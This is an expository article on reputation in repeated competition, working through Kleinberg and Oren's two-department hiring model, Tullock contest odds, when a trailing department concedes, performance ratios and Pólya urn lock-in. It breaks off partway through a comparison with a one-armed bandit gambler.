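# Reputation in repeated competition: how past results shape future payoffs and when the weaker player gives way

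## What reputation means in a repeated game

In game theory and economics, a reputation is something that carries over from one round of a competition to the next and changes what the competitors can expect in that next round. Economists study it with repeated games, in which the same players repeatedly face the same kind of choice. Much of this research is about how an early win can grow into a lead when rivals are unequal in strength, and when the weaker rival does better to stop competing for the best prize and take a lesser one.

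Two university departments, A and B, hire in the same field. Every spring each has one post to fill and time to make one offer. One new graduate is outstanding, and another is good but clearly weaker. Suppose hiring the first is worth 1 to either department and hiring the second is worth 0.35, a figure invented to keep the arithmetic short. If the departments make offers to different people, both fill their posts. If both pursue the outstanding graduate, one gets her and the other hires nobody that year. Kleinberg and Oren (2014) built a model of hiring on this dilemma in *Dynamic Models of Reputation and Competition in Job-Market Matching*. Theorists call a single spring's hiring, with its players, options and payoffs, the stage game.

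### Who wins when both compete

To say who gets the graduate when both departments want her, a model needs a contest function, a rule that turns the strengths of the two sides into chances of winning. The most common one bears the name of the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study rent-seeking, the spending of money to win favours from government. Under the Tullock contest function each side wins with a probability equal to its share of the total strength:

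chance that side 1 wins = x1 / (x1 + x2)

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A wins three times in four. Kleinberg and Oren measure a department's strength by the number of outstanding graduates it has hired so far, and they start each department at 1 so that both have a chance. In most of the work that Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya review in *Contest Functions*, x1 and x2 are efforts, meaning the money or hours that each side chooses to spend. The formula is the same, but a department can't choose its current strength because its past hiring has already set it.

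Only the ratio of the two strengths matters, so records of 30 and 10 give the same odds as 3 and 1. A single success therefore moves the odds less when the records are longer. Going from 3–1 to 3–2 raises B's chance from 25% to 40%, while going from 30–10 to 30–11 raises it only to about 27%.

A more general version raises each strength to a power before taking shares. With strengths of 3 and 1, a power of 2 gives the stronger side a 9/10 chance of winning instead of 3/4. As the power goes to zero, the contest becomes a coin toss, and as it grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win. The plain version, with a power of 1, can also be derived by modeling luck, an approach Jia and colleagues trace to earlier work by Hirshleifer and Riley. If each side's strength is multiplied by an independent random draw from an exponential distribution (many small values, a few large ones)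 and the higher product wins, the first side's chance of winning is exactly x1/(x1 + x2).

### What later seasons add

Suppose A has a record of 2 and B a record of 1, so A is the leader and B the laggard. If they compete for only one spring, B should settle for the weaker graduate, who is worth a guaranteed 0.35, while pursuing the outstanding graduate gives B a one-in-three chance of 1, worth 0.333 on average. Game theorists call B's choice a concession.

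Now suppose the competition runs for two springs. Backward induction solves a game with a known end by working out what the players will do in the last round, for every position they might be in, and then using those answers to solve the round before. A pursues the outstanding graduate in both springs because, with these numbers, that gives it the highest payoff.

In the last spring, B only has to consider that spring's payoff. If the records are level at 2–2, B's chance is one half, which beats 0.35, so it competes and expects 0.5. If A has moved ahead to 3–1, B's chance is one quarter, so it takes the weaker graduate and gets 0.35. These two figures are continuation values, the payoffs B expects from the rest of the game given the current records.

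In the first spring, if B competes, it has one chance in three of hiring the outstanding graduate and entering the last spring level with A, for a total of 1 + 0.5. It has two chances in three of hiring nobody and entering the last spring at 3–1, for a total of 0 + 0.35. The average is 0.733. If B concedes, it gets 0.35 now, but A hires the outstanding graduate unopposed, so B enters the last spring at 3–1 and expects another 0.35, for a total of 0.70. With a second spring ahead, B should therefore compete, even though competing yields less than conceding in the first spring alone.

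That calculation gives next year's hire the same weight as this year's. Players usually discount future payoffs, multiplying a payoff one round away by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, a payoff two rounds away by δ², and so on. In the MIT lecture *Repeated Games*, Sadler relates the factor to the interest rate r by δ = 1/(1 + r), so a δ of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11%. At that δ, a payoff of 1 in every round forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. For department B, competing is worth 0.333 + 0.4δ and conceding is worth 0.35 + 0.35δ, so competing is better only when δ is above one third. A head of department who will retire soon and cares little about what happens afterwards might reasonably concede where a more patient one would compete.

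Repetition alone does not have this effect. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath 2007) gives the standard example, the prisoners' dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play 100 rounds and both know which is the last, both defect in round 100, whatever has happened before. Nothing done in round 99 can therefore change round 100, so both defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. The departments avoid this outcome because each spring's result changes the odds in the next. Backward induction still works for them, but it has to be done separately for every pair of records they might reach.

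Theorists can't solve a game by working backward from the last round if it has no last round. Instead, they propose a strategy for each player and check that no player could gain by departing from its strategy once and then returning to it.

### A record and a belief

The link between one spring and the next in this example is a public tally of past results. Call it reputation as a record. Its defining feature is that it enters the odds directly:

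- At 3–1, department B wins a contested graduate one time in four.
- If it wins her, the tally becomes 3–2, and next spring it wins two times in five.

Strictly speaking, this kind of game is a stochastic game, because past play changes the payoffs available later through a quantity that the players' actions affect, in this case the hiring tally. By contrast, in the baseline repeated game in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2024), the rounds are linked only because players choose to react to past play.

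Economists more often treat reputation as a belief. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, defines a player's reputation as the opponents' belief about that player's type, where a type is a characteristic the others cannot see. Typically, the player is either an ordinary one, who weighs gains and losses, or a commitment type, who follows one fixed rule regardless of the payoff. Opponents update their belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

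Suppose some departments have a dean who insists on pursuing the outstanding graduate every year. A thinks there is a 10% chance that B has such a dean, and thinks an ordinary department in B's position would pursue the graduate half the time.

- B pursues her. A expected to see this with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.
- A's belief that B has the stubborn dean rises from 10% to 0.1/0.55, about 18%.

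If B pursues a second time, and an ordinary department would still have had a 50% chance of doing the same, the belief rises to about 31%. If B goes for the weaker graduate even once, the belief falls to zero, because the stubborn dean would never have allowed that. After an action that the commitment type always takes, the new belief equals the old belief divided by the probability that observers had given to the action. Toughness therefore raises a reputation most when it is surprising, and has no effect when everybody expected it from either type.

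A department with a formidable record may also seem unlikely to back down, but its record depends on results, while beliefs about its dean depend on the dean's actions. If B pursues the graduate and loses her, the attempt is still evidence that its dean is stubborn, even though its tally stays at 1. If every department knew every other dean's type, there would be no uncertainty about type for actions to resolve, but a 3–1 record would still produce 3–1 odds.

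Both senses share an idea that Wilson (2009), in *Reputations in games and markets*, puts at the centre of the subject. A reputation is a state variable, a quantity that sums up the relevant past and affects later opportunities, and a player has to weigh what an action earns now against its effect on that quantity. A firm can build its reputation at some cost, or it can "milk" it, taking profits today while its standing declines.

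"Reputation" is also used more loosely. Suppose a seller can spend e on making a good product, buyers pay 1 if they trust it, and they never buy again after being cheated. Honest dealing earns 1 − e in every round, worth (1 − e)/(1 − δ) in total, while cheating earns 1 once. The seller stays honest if δ is at least e. People would naturally say that the seller is protecting its reputation. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, prefers to call this trust, because buyers expect the seller to do something, and keeps "reputation" for cases where they believe the seller to be something. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, point out that in a plain repeated game, the game that remains after any history is identical to the original. Honest dealing and permanent distrust are both possible equilibria, and however many good products the seller has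 delivered, theory alone gives buyers no more reason to expect another than they had at the start.

### Which outcomes count as equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep to theirs. This definition is too permissive for games that unfold over time, because it allows equilibria that depend on threats nobody would carry out.

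We can see how by changing the numbers. The departments have equal records, only one spring remains, the weaker graduate is worth 0.8, and A makes its offer first, in public. B announces that it will pursue the outstanding graduate no matter what A does. If A believes this, its best reply is to take the weaker graduate for 0.8, since a contest would give it only 0.5. B then hires the outstanding graduate unopposed and has no reason to change its plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if A ignores the announcement and makes its offer to the outstanding graduate, B will drop its threat, because carrying it out would give B an expected 0.5 and hiring the weaker graduate would give it 0.8.

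Subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such cases by requiring the strategies to be best replies to one another from every point in the game onward, including points the players never reach. According to Econlib, Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in 1965 to weed out economically unreasonable equilibria. In a finite game where everyone sees everything, backward induction finds the subgame perfect equilibria.

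Hidden types cause a further difficulty. If A does not know whether B has a stubborn dean, A cannot tell what B's best reply would be for the rest of the game. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, dealt with this by making beliefs part of the equilibrium. In a sequential equilibrium, every decision must be optimal for the remainder of the game, given what the player believes at that moment about what has happened so far. The beliefs must also meet a requirement, which Kreps and Ramey (1987) restate in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*. Along the path that play is supposed to follow, beliefs come from the strategies by Bayes' rule. The rule cannot be used off that path, because a player who sees something that had probability zero would have to divide by zero. Beliefs there are found by supposing that every player takes every available action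 with at least some tiny probability, computing the beliefs, and then letting those tiny probabilities shrink to zero.

### When the laggard should contest

Department B's sum in the two-spring example has a general form. Write p for the laggard's chance of winning if it contests, v for the better prize, c for whatever contesting costs, and s for the safe, lesser payoff. Let W, L and S be its continuation values after it has won, lost or settled. The laggard should contest when

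p(v + δW) + (1 − p)δL − c > s + δS

and concede otherwise. On the left are the prize and the better standing that a win would bring, weighted by the chance of winning, together with the worse standing that follows a loss. On the right are the safe payoff and the standing that goes with having settled.

In the hiring rivalry contesting costs nothing beyond the risk of an empty post, so c is zero. L and S are also equal, because the tally moves to 3–1 whether A beats B to the outstanding graduate or hires her unopposed. The inequality then shrinks to

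p(v + δ(W − L)) > s

which, with δ = 1, reads 1/3 × (1 + 0.5 − 0.35) = 0.383 against 0.35. The term W − L is the value of the better standing by itself. In a last round it is zero, and the laggard compares only pv with s. Before that, a laggard with poor odds may still have good reason to contest if one win would improve its later prospects enough. A large deficit can count against it twice over, through a low p now and through a W that is hardly better than L, since one win may leave it still far behind.

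When reputation is a belief about a player's type, L and S usually differ. Rivals may still believe that a player who fights and loses is the type that never gives in, but settling shows them that it is not. S therefore has to account for what rivals will do once they know this.

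## Two departments hiring over a few seasons

Kleinberg and Oren circulated their model of two hiring departments in 2014 and published it in the proceedings of a theoretical computer science conference in January 2015. With only a few seasons, we can solve the game by hand and see exactly when the weaker department stops competing and how much total payoff the two departments lose through their rivalry.

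### The rules

The game lasts k rounds, one for each hiring season, and both departments know k from the start. Each round has two new candidates, one worth 1 and the other worth q, a number between 0 and 1. As before, each department makes one offer a season, and the loser of a contest hires no one.

Each department has two running totals. Its reputation is the tally of top candidates that sets its odds, and its utility is the total quality of everyone it has hired. A weaker hire adds q to utility and nothing to reputation, so a department that hires its second choice every year keeps the reputation it started with. Kleinberg and Oren justify leaving weaker hires out of reputation on the grounds that people rank departments largely by their strongest members, so a small department with several stars can easily rank above a much larger one.

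Departments want only utility, and they value reputation only for the better odds it brings in later contests. There is no discounting.

The limit of one offer per season makes it risky to try for the star. If a rejected department still had time to approach the weaker candidate, both departments would always try for the star first.

### Payoffs from one round to the next

Let a and b be the reputations of A and B, with A ahead or level. Write A(k; a, b) for the total A expects from k remaining rounds, and B(k; a, b) for the total B expects. With no rounds left, both totals are zero.

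If both pursue the top candidate:

A(k; a, b) = a/(a+b) × [1 + A(k−1; a+1, b)] + b/(a+b) × A(k−1; a, b+1)

B(k; a, b) = b/(a+b) × [1 + B(k−1; a, b+1)] + a/(a+b) × B(k−1; a+1, b)

If A pursues the top candidate and B settles for the weaker one:

A(k; a, b) = 1 + A(k−1; a+1, b)

B(k; a, b) = q + B(k−1; a+1, b)

In all four lines, the payoff from k rounds depends only on payoffs from k − 1 rounds, so backward induction can start with a single round and build up. B contests when its contested payoff is higher than its uncontested one. With p equal to b/(a+b), and W and L as before, that comes to

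p(1 + W − L) > q

which is the earlier condition for the laggard, with a top prize of 1, a safe payoff of q and no discounting.

### Choosing among several equilibria

These formulas assume that the leader pursues the top candidate, which is natural but not required by the rules of the game. Take a single round with records of 2–1 and q = 0.7. If A pursues the star and B settles, neither wants to switch. The same is true if A settles and B, despite its worse record, hires the star unopposed. When A expects B to pursue the star, contesting would give A a two-in-three chance of a payoff of 1, worth 0.667 on average, while the weaker candidate is worth a certain 0.7.

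There can also be equilibria in which the departments choose at random. With level records, one round and q = 0.6, each department pursues the star with probability 7/8 in one such equilibrium. Each then expects 0.5625, less than the 0.6 it would get from hiring the weaker candidate unopposed. Together they expect 1.125, compared with 1.6 if each pursued a different candidate.

Kleinberg and Oren therefore select what they call the canonical equilibrium. In every round the leader pursues the top candidate, and the laggard makes whichever offer gives it the higher total payoff, counting all later rounds. It is as if the leader chooses first each season and the laggard responds.

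That choice has some support, because the equilibrium in which A steps aside is fragile. In the 2–1 example, A gains only 0.033 by stepping aside if B pursues the star. If B pursues the weaker candidate instead, A has given up a certain 1 for a two-thirds chance of 0.7. A should therefore step aside only if it is more than 94% sure that B will pursue the star. But the choice also rules out, by assumption, any gain to B from a reputation for stubbornness, because A never backs off, whatever it expects B to do.

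Two tie-breaking rules complete the definition:

- A laggard that expects exactly the same from contesting and settling will settle.
- When the records are level, A counts as the leader.

Being called the leader matters when B would rather settle. With one round left, level records and q = 0.6, A gets 1 and B gets 0.6, although they differ only in that label. In a contest between equals, the label doesn't change A's odds, which stay at one half.

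### Why a department that concedes never comes back

In the canonical equilibrium, a laggard that settles once also settles in every later round. A department that sat out a season and then tried again would always have done better to try first.

Suppose B trails 2–1 and plans to settle in one of the next two springs and contest the other. If B settles first, A hires this spring's star unopposed, and B then contests at 3–1, with one chance in four of winning. If B contests first, it does so at 2–1, with one chance in three. In either order, B collects q once, plus 1 if it wins its contest, and the record after two springs is 3–2 if B won and 4–1 if it lost. B therefore does better to contest first, since the order changes only its odds of winning. The advantage is larger still if B, having won, has a better option than settling in the second spring.

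The same reasoning applies whatever the departments' records and however many rounds are left. Settling widens the gap and leaves one fewer round in which a better reputation could help, so a department that didn't think the contest worthwhile before settling has less reason to compete afterwards. Any contests therefore happen in consecutive rounds at the start of the game. After that, the leader takes the star and the laggard takes the other candidate in every remaining round.

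Kleinberg and Oren compare the laggard to a gambler with a one-armed bandit problem, who chooses repeatedly between a machine with unknown odds and one with known odds. Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, showed that for a broad class of ways to weight future rewards, a gambler who plays the known machine once should stay with it. The gambler learns nothing from the known machine, so there is no more reason to try the unknown one on the next turn. B's position is worse than the gambler's because its odds decline while it plays safe. Unlike the gambler, B also has a rival, A, which it may overtake. A then has to decide whether to keep competing.

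The result that giving way is permanent depends on the rule that weaker hires add nothing to reputation. Suppose instead that each one added its quality, 0.6. If a department trailing 3–1 settled for a weaker hire for one season, the reputations would become 4–1.6, and its chance in the next contest would rise from 25% to about 29%. The argument for fighting first would then fail, because waiting would improve the department's odds. Real departments sometimes rebuild through solid appointments before they compete for stars again, and the model does not allow for this.

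### Why the leader doesn't step aside

The canonical strategies are an equilibrium only if the leader, too, can't gain by deviating. When B contests, A could avoid the risk by taking the weaker candidate itself, but Kleinberg and Oren prove that it never gains by doing so. They use induction on the number of rounds to prove jointly that the strategies are subgame perfect, that concession is permanent, and that the leader always expects at least as much as the laggard. The proof also uses the fact that a department's expected total never falls when its own reputation rises and never rises when its rival's does.

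Suppose A steps aside in favour of B this spring. What happens next spring falls into one of three cases.

If both departments would fight next spring, playing safe now only postpones the fight and lets B gain a star in the meantime. Like the laggard, A does at least as well by fighting now and playing safe later.

If B is still behind and would settle next spring even after this free gain, it would settle for good, and a win now could add at most one star to its total. But A would consider stepping aside only if its chance of winning were below q, and B's chance is no better than A's, so B wouldn't want the contest.

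In the remaining case, the records were level and A, having stepped aside, becomes the laggard and settles from then on. A gets q in every round. If A had contested, its expected payoff would have been at least as high as B's, and B can always get q in every round by settling. So A gains nothing by stepping aside here either.

### One, two and three seasons with q = 0.6

Let both departments start at 1, and let the weaker candidate be worth 0.6. If there is only one season, department B settles for the weaker candidate, because 0.6 is more than the 0.5 it would expect from contesting, which gives it an even chance of 1.

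With two seasons, whoever loses a contest in the first will trail 2–1 in the second. Its chance there is one in three, so it will settle for 0.6 and leave the winner a free star. B's calculation in the first season is therefore:

- Contest: 1/2 × (1 + 1) + 1/2 × (0 + 0.6) = 1.3
- Settle: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

The candidates and B's odds are the same as in the one-season game, but B now contests because a win also brings it the next star without a contest.

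With three seasons, the loser of the opening contest trails 2–1 with two seasons left. Settling in both is worth 1.2. If the loser is B, winning the next contest would level the score at 2–2, but A would still count as the leader in the last season, so B would get 0.6 there. Contesting is therefore worth 1/3 × 1.6 + 2/3 × 0.6, or about 0.93. If the loser is A, a win would make it the leader at 2–2 and bring it an uncontested star in the last season, so contesting is worth 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0.6, or about 1.07. Both figures are below 1.2, so the loser settles whichever department it is. In the opening season, B expects 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 1.2 = 2.1 from contesting and 1.8 from settling, so it contests. The departments compete once, and the loser then concedes for the rest of the game.

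To measure what the rivalry costs, Kleinberg and Oren use the performance ratio, the departments' total payoff in the canonical equilibrium divided by the highest total they could reach together. The highest total is k(1 + q), which they get if both candidates find a post every season. A contest doesn't cost the departments the star, because one of them always hires her. It costs them the weaker candidate, to whom nobody made an offer. The ratio is therefore

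1 − q × (expected number of contests) / (k(1 + q))

With one season there is no contest and the ratio is 1. With two seasons the departments get 2.6 of a possible 3.2, a ratio of 0.8125. With three they get 4.2 of 4.8, or 0.875.

The same recursions give the results for longer games:

| Seasons | B's payoff if it contests the first | B's payoff if it settles | What happens | Performance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
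| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | B settles | 1 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | One contest, then the loser settles | 0.8125 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.8 | One contest, then the loser settles | 0.875 |
| 7 | 5.3 | 4.2 | One contest, then the loser settles | 0.946 |
| 8 | 5.7 | 4.8 | The loser of the first contest tries again | 0.891 |

With two to seven seasons, a single contest decides all the later seasons, and its cost is spread over more years as the number of seasons grows. With eight seasons, the department that loses the first contest tries again, because enough seasons remain to make a second contest worthwhile. At 2–1 with seven seasons left, contesting is worth 4.233 to that department, while settling is worth 4.2.

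That narrow margin depends on the rule for indifferent laggards. If the first loser wins its second attempt, the records are 2–2 and the departments contest a third time. Whoever loses that contest trails 3–2 with five seasons left, and it expects exactly 3 whether it contests again or settles. Under the rule it settles, so the winner gets five free stars. If it fought on instead, the winner would expect 4.16 from those five seasons, not 5. Reaching 2–2 would then be worth less, so the loser of the first contest would no longer find the second attempt worthwhile (4.09 against 4.2). Making q very slightly smaller has the same effect, because it breaks the indifference in favour of fighting. A weaker second candidate can therefore lead to fewer contests, although one would expect it to encourage them, because a department has less reason to catch up with a rival if it will immediately have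 to fight again.

### When nobody competes

The two-season example suggests that a laggard needs enough seasons ahead of it to justify a contest. A simple bound shows how many. Consider the best case for B. Its chance of winning is at most one half, because it is behind or level. After a win, the most it can get from the remaining k − 1 rounds is a star in each, for a total of k − 1. After a loss, it can still settle every time and get (k − 1)q. Putting these into B's condition for contesting gives

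1/2 × [1 + (k − 1) − (k − 1)q] > q

and, after rearranging, k > (k + 1)q. If q is at least k/(k + 1), this fails even in the best case. B then settles in the first round and, since concession is permanent, in all the others. No contest ever takes place, whatever records the departments start with.

The threshold is 1/2 for one round, 2/3 for two, and 3/4 for three. If the weaker candidate is worth 0.9, the departments won't compete in any game of nine rounds or fewer. A star then adds only 0.1 a year, and it takes many years for that gain to make up for the risk of an empty post.

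A laggard that is well behind needs longer still. Keeping its actual chance p in the calculation, where the bound above used one half, gives

k − 1 > (q/p − 1)/(1 − q)

With q = 0.6 and records of 3–1, the right-hand side is 3.5, so B can't profit from a contest with four or fewer rounds left. B may not profit with five or more either, because the bound assumes that one win would secure every later star, and at 3–1 one win only brings B to 3–2. For example, with six rounds left, contesting is worth 3.25 to B and settling is worth 3.6.

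### When they compete exactly once

For departments that start level, Kleinberg and Oren identify a range in which there is certain to be exactly one contest:

q/(1 − q) < k ≤ 1/(1 − q)

The upper limit says the same thing as q ≥ (k − 1)/k, which is the no-contest condition for a game of k − 1 rounds. Whatever happens in the first round, then, nobody competes afterwards. The winner collects k − 1 and the loser collects (k − 1)q. Knowing this, B contests the first round if

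1/2 × [1 + (k − 1)] + 1/2 × (k − 1)q > kq

This rearranges to k > (k + 1)q again, or k > q/(1 − q), which is the lower limit.

The two limits are exactly 1 apart, so for any q the range contains exactly one whole number. That number is the length, in seasons, of the shortest game in which two equal departments compete at all. For q = 0.6, the range runs from 1.5 to 2.5, so the shortest such game lasts two seasons. For q = 0.75, the range runs from 3 to 4 and excludes the lower limit, so the shortest such game lasts four seasons.

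Games outside the range can also have exactly one contest. This happens when q = 0.6 and the game lasts three to seven seasons. In those games, the first loser settles because its chance of winning at 2–1 is poor. Inside the range, it would settle even if its chance were still one half.

### How bad the losses can get

A department that settles every season is sure of kq, because the leader is always pursuing the other candidate. The laggard therefore never expects less than kq, and the leader never expects less than the laggard. Together they get at least 2kq of a possible k(1 + q), so the performance ratio is at least

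2q/(1 + q)

At q = 0.9 this bound is about 0.95, and as q approaches 1 the possible loss disappears. The bound is weak for small q, but we can get a second one. One department or the other hires the star every season, so the total is at least k and the ratio is at least 1/(1 + q). The two bounds meet at q = 1/2, where both equal 2/3, so the ratio is always at least 2/3, whatever the value of q, the starting records or the number of seasons.

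When a game is just long enough to start a contest, the performance ratio comes very close to the bound of 2q/(1 + q). Suppose q is 0.66 and k is 2. Contesting the first season is worth 1.33 to each department and settling is worth 1.32 to B, so they contest. The performance ratio is 0.801, and the bound is 0.795. The departments are competing for a star this year and another next year, but each expects only 0.01 more than it would get by taking the second best both years. If q rises to 2/3, B settles from the start and the ratio jumps to 1.

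Kleinberg and Oren prove the general version. When q/(1 − q) is just below a whole number and the game has that number of rounds, the ratio comes arbitrarily close to 2q/(1 + q). Their proof shows that the ratio falls to its lower bound at that length, although they describe it as "maximized" there in their introduction.

When q is above 1/2, looking ahead can do harm. Departments that cared only about the current season would never compete, and both candidates would always find posts. Adding a second or third season can give the departments a reason to compete. Over a very long series of seasons, the ratio returns to 1 because one department eventually gives up competing.

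When q is below 1/2, the one-season game has the lowest ratio possible for that q, 1/(1 + q), because two departments with level records both pursue the star and the weaker candidate gets no offer. At q = 0.35 the ratio is 0.741. A second season raises it to 0.870, because the department that loses the first contest trails 2–1 and settles for the weaker candidate. A third season lowers it to 0.798, because the department trailing 2–1 still has two seasons left and contests the star once more, as in the earlier two-spring example. If it wins, both departments pursue the star again in the last season.

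## The same two departments over many seasons

One extra season can raise or lower the performance ratio sharply when there have been only a few, but the outcome over hundreds of seasons is easier to describe. As long as both departments pursue the star every spring, their records grow exactly like the contents of a Pólya urn, a random process that Eggenberger and Pólya described in 1923.

### Pólya's urn

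An urn holds one blue ball and one red ball. Someone draws a ball without looking, puts it back, adds another ball of the same colour, and keeps repeating these steps. If the first ball drawn is blue, the urn holds two blue balls and one red for the second draw, so the chance of drawing blue rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

Blue balls in an urn represent A's reputation and red balls represent B's. Each department's chance of winning a contested star is its share of the combined reputation, which equals the chance of drawing a ball of its colour. Each win adds one ball of the winner's colour.

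After two draws the urn holds three blue and one red, two of each, or one blue and three red. The chance of three blue is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the chance of three red is the same, which leaves 1/3 for two of each. In general, after t draws there are t + 1 possible contents, all equally likely. After 99 contests, A has a 1% chance of having won all 99 and the same chance of having won exactly 50. If every contest were a fair coin toss, A would win exactly 50 about 8% of the time and would practically never win all 99.

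The contents are equally likely because the order of wins doesn't affect the probability. Suppose A wins two contests out of three. The order AAB has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, and both ABA and BAA have probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4. All three come to 1/12. In general, a particular sequence with a wins for A and b wins for B has probability

a! b! / (t + 1)!

where t = a + b and a! means 1 × 2 × … × a. There are t!/(a! b!) such sequences, so together they have probability 1/(t + 1), whatever a is.

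A coin can produce the same results as the urn. Its probability of heads is chosen between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and stays fixed for t tosses. Heads count as wins for A. Averaged over all possible choices of that probability, a particular sequence with a heads and b tails again has probability a! b!/(t + 1)!, so nobody could tell from the list of winners alone whether it came from the urn or the coin. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, derives this from a theorem of de Finetti about random sequences whose order doesn't matter.

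In the long run, the proportion of heads settles at the coin's bias, and every bias was equally likely. A's share of the combined reputation therefore also settles at a random value, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Economists call this effect lock-in. Pemantle remarks that people outside probability theory often need a lengthy explanation before they accept that the urn has a random limit.

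Unlike the coin, which has a bias before the first toss, the two departments start out identical. If A holds 80% of the combined reputation after 100 contests, that is due to luck, mostly in the early contests. The first win raises a department's share from 50% to 67%, while the hundredth contest changes it by less than one percentage point.

The distribution of long-run shares depends on the starting record. If the contests never stop, a department trailing 3–1 has a 1/8 chance of a long-run share above one half. The race formula in *First to reach n game* (2025) gives the same result, with the leader having a 7/8 chance of winning a very long race. From 30–10, the trailing department's chance of ending up ahead is only about 1 in 1,900, although its chance of winning the next contest is still one in four.

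Close rivals can take a long time to settle which one leads. Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes*, study the time of the last tie, after which one side leads for good. In the plain urn, the chance that a tie is still to come after t rounds falls only in proportion to 1/√t, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

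### The share at which the laggard gives way

The records follow the urn only until one department quits. From then on the leader hires every star, and its share climbs towards 100%.

Suppose B is behind, many seasons remain, and B's share of the combined reputation has roughly settled at p. If p is above q, B should contest, because it expects more from this season's contest alone than from the weaker candidate, and a win can't hurt its later prospects. If p is below q, B loses an average of q − p each time it contests, so it has a reason to contest only if its share might still rise enough to make up for the loss. That becomes less likely with each further contest, so in a very long game B quits if its share settles below q.

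The long-run share is uniformly distributed, so when q is below 1/2, each department's share settles below q with probability q. Both shares can't settle below q, so the probability that one department quits is 2q. With probability 1 − 2q, both shares settle above q and the departments compete for every star as long as the game lasts. When q is 1/2 or more, the laggard's share always settles below q, so one department always quits.

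Take q = 0.3. One department eventually gives up with probability 0.6. From then on, the two together collect 1.3 a season, while departments that keep competing collect 1. The long-run average is 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 1.18 a season out of a possible 1.3, a performance ratio of about 0.908. For any q below 1/2 the limiting ratio is

(1 + 2q²) / (1 + q)

and for larger q it is 1.

| Value of the weaker candidate, q | Chance that one department quits | Ratio with one season | Ratio in the long run |
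|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.909 | 0.927 |
| 0.2247 | 0.449 | 0.817 | 0.899 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.769 | 0.908 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.714 | 0.943 |

The long-run ratio is lowest at q = √1.5 − 1, about 0.2247, where it is 0.89898 (Kleinberg and Oren give 0.898). When q is very small, the departments usually compete forever, but the candidate they leave unhired is worth little. When q is close to 1/2, that candidate is worth much more, but one department nearly always quits.

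The leader gets almost all the benefit when its rival quits. With q = 0.3, a laggard whose share of the stars has settled at 0.29 gains only 0.01 a season by taking the weaker candidate instead, while the leader goes from winning 71% of the stars to winning all of them. If the laggard's share had settled at 0.31, it would have kept competing, and the leader would have won 69% of the stars forever. A slightly different run of early results can therefore change the leader's payoff a lot while barely changing the laggard's.

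### Why hope runs out after about ln k contests

We can also use the coin to estimate how long a laggard needs to become convinced. Suppose B has share p, below q, when the departments' combined reputation is t. The chance that the coin's bias in B's favour is above q shrinks roughly like e^(−2t(q−p)²). This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray from their expected values.

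Kleinberg and Oren then give B every benefit of the doubt. If the bias is above q, they suppose that B hires the star in every remaining season. If it isn't, they suppose that B loses only this season's weaker candidate and settles from then on. For q below 1/2, and once t is past a modest minimum, they show that B quits for good if

3e^(−2t(q−p)²) × [(k − 1)(1 − q) + 1] ≤ q − p

where k is the number of seasons left. The left-hand side is an upper bound on the chance of good news, multiplied by the most that good news could be worth. The right-hand side is the average cost of one more contest. When q is above 1/2, the exponent has 1/2 in place of q, because B's hope is then to overtake A.

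The number of seasons multiplies the left-hand side, but the exponential shrinks very fast as t grows. The t needed to satisfy the inequality therefore grows only with the natural logarithm of k. With q = 0.3 and p = 0.2, a combined reputation of 498 is enough to make B quit with 1,000 seasons left, and 843 is enough with a million left. These are upper limits on the reputation needed, and B may well quit much earlier.

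The uniform distribution describes departments that keep competing, but departments in the actual game quit at times that depend on their records. To extend the result to the whole game, Kleinberg and Oren therefore start their proof with a modified game in which both departments must compete for the first t seasons and may do as they like afterwards.

1. Forcing one more contest never raises either department's expected payoff. If both would have competed anyway, nothing changes. If the laggard would have settled, the rule makes it do something it likes less, and the leader has to risk a star it would have had for nothing. The free game therefore yields at least as much in total as the forced one.
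2. After t forced contests the urn result applies exactly, and all t + 1 possible records are equally likely. For q below 1/2, the laggard's share is clearly below q with probability close to 2q.
3. If t is a suitable multiple of ln k, a laggard with such a share quits at once. The proof assumes the worst about all other cases, namely that the departments compete until the end.
4. The forced seasons cost little, because ln k becomes negligible next to k.

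This argument proves that the long-run ratio is at least (1 + 2q²)/(1 + q). Kleinberg and Oren state this value as the exact limit, which also requires a matching upper bound that isn't hard to prove. Whatever the laggard's record, competing is worthwhile if the game is long enough, because even a small chance that its share settles above q brings a gain proportional to k. As k grows, the laggard therefore quits only after more and more contests, when its share has nearly settled, and it never quits while its share is above q. The chance of quitting therefore can't exceed 2q in the limit, which gives the upper bound.

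The theorem is of little use for games of realistic length. For q = 0.3 and one choice of error term, it guarantees a ratio of about 0.837, but only for games of more than e^16,000 seasons. The true ratio may come close to its limit much sooner, but this proof doesn't show how soon. In the earlier example with q = 0.35, the ratio was 0.798 after three seasons, and its limit is 0.922.

### How far the laggard resembles a gambler

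The coin also makes the comparison with a one-armed bandit more exact. Imagine a gambler tossing a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. A toss pays 1 for heads and nothing for tails, and the gambler can take a guaranteed *q* instead of tossing. After *a* heads and *b* tails, the chance of heads on the next toss is (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 2). A department that started at 1–1 and has won *a* contests and lost *b* has the same chance of winning the next one.

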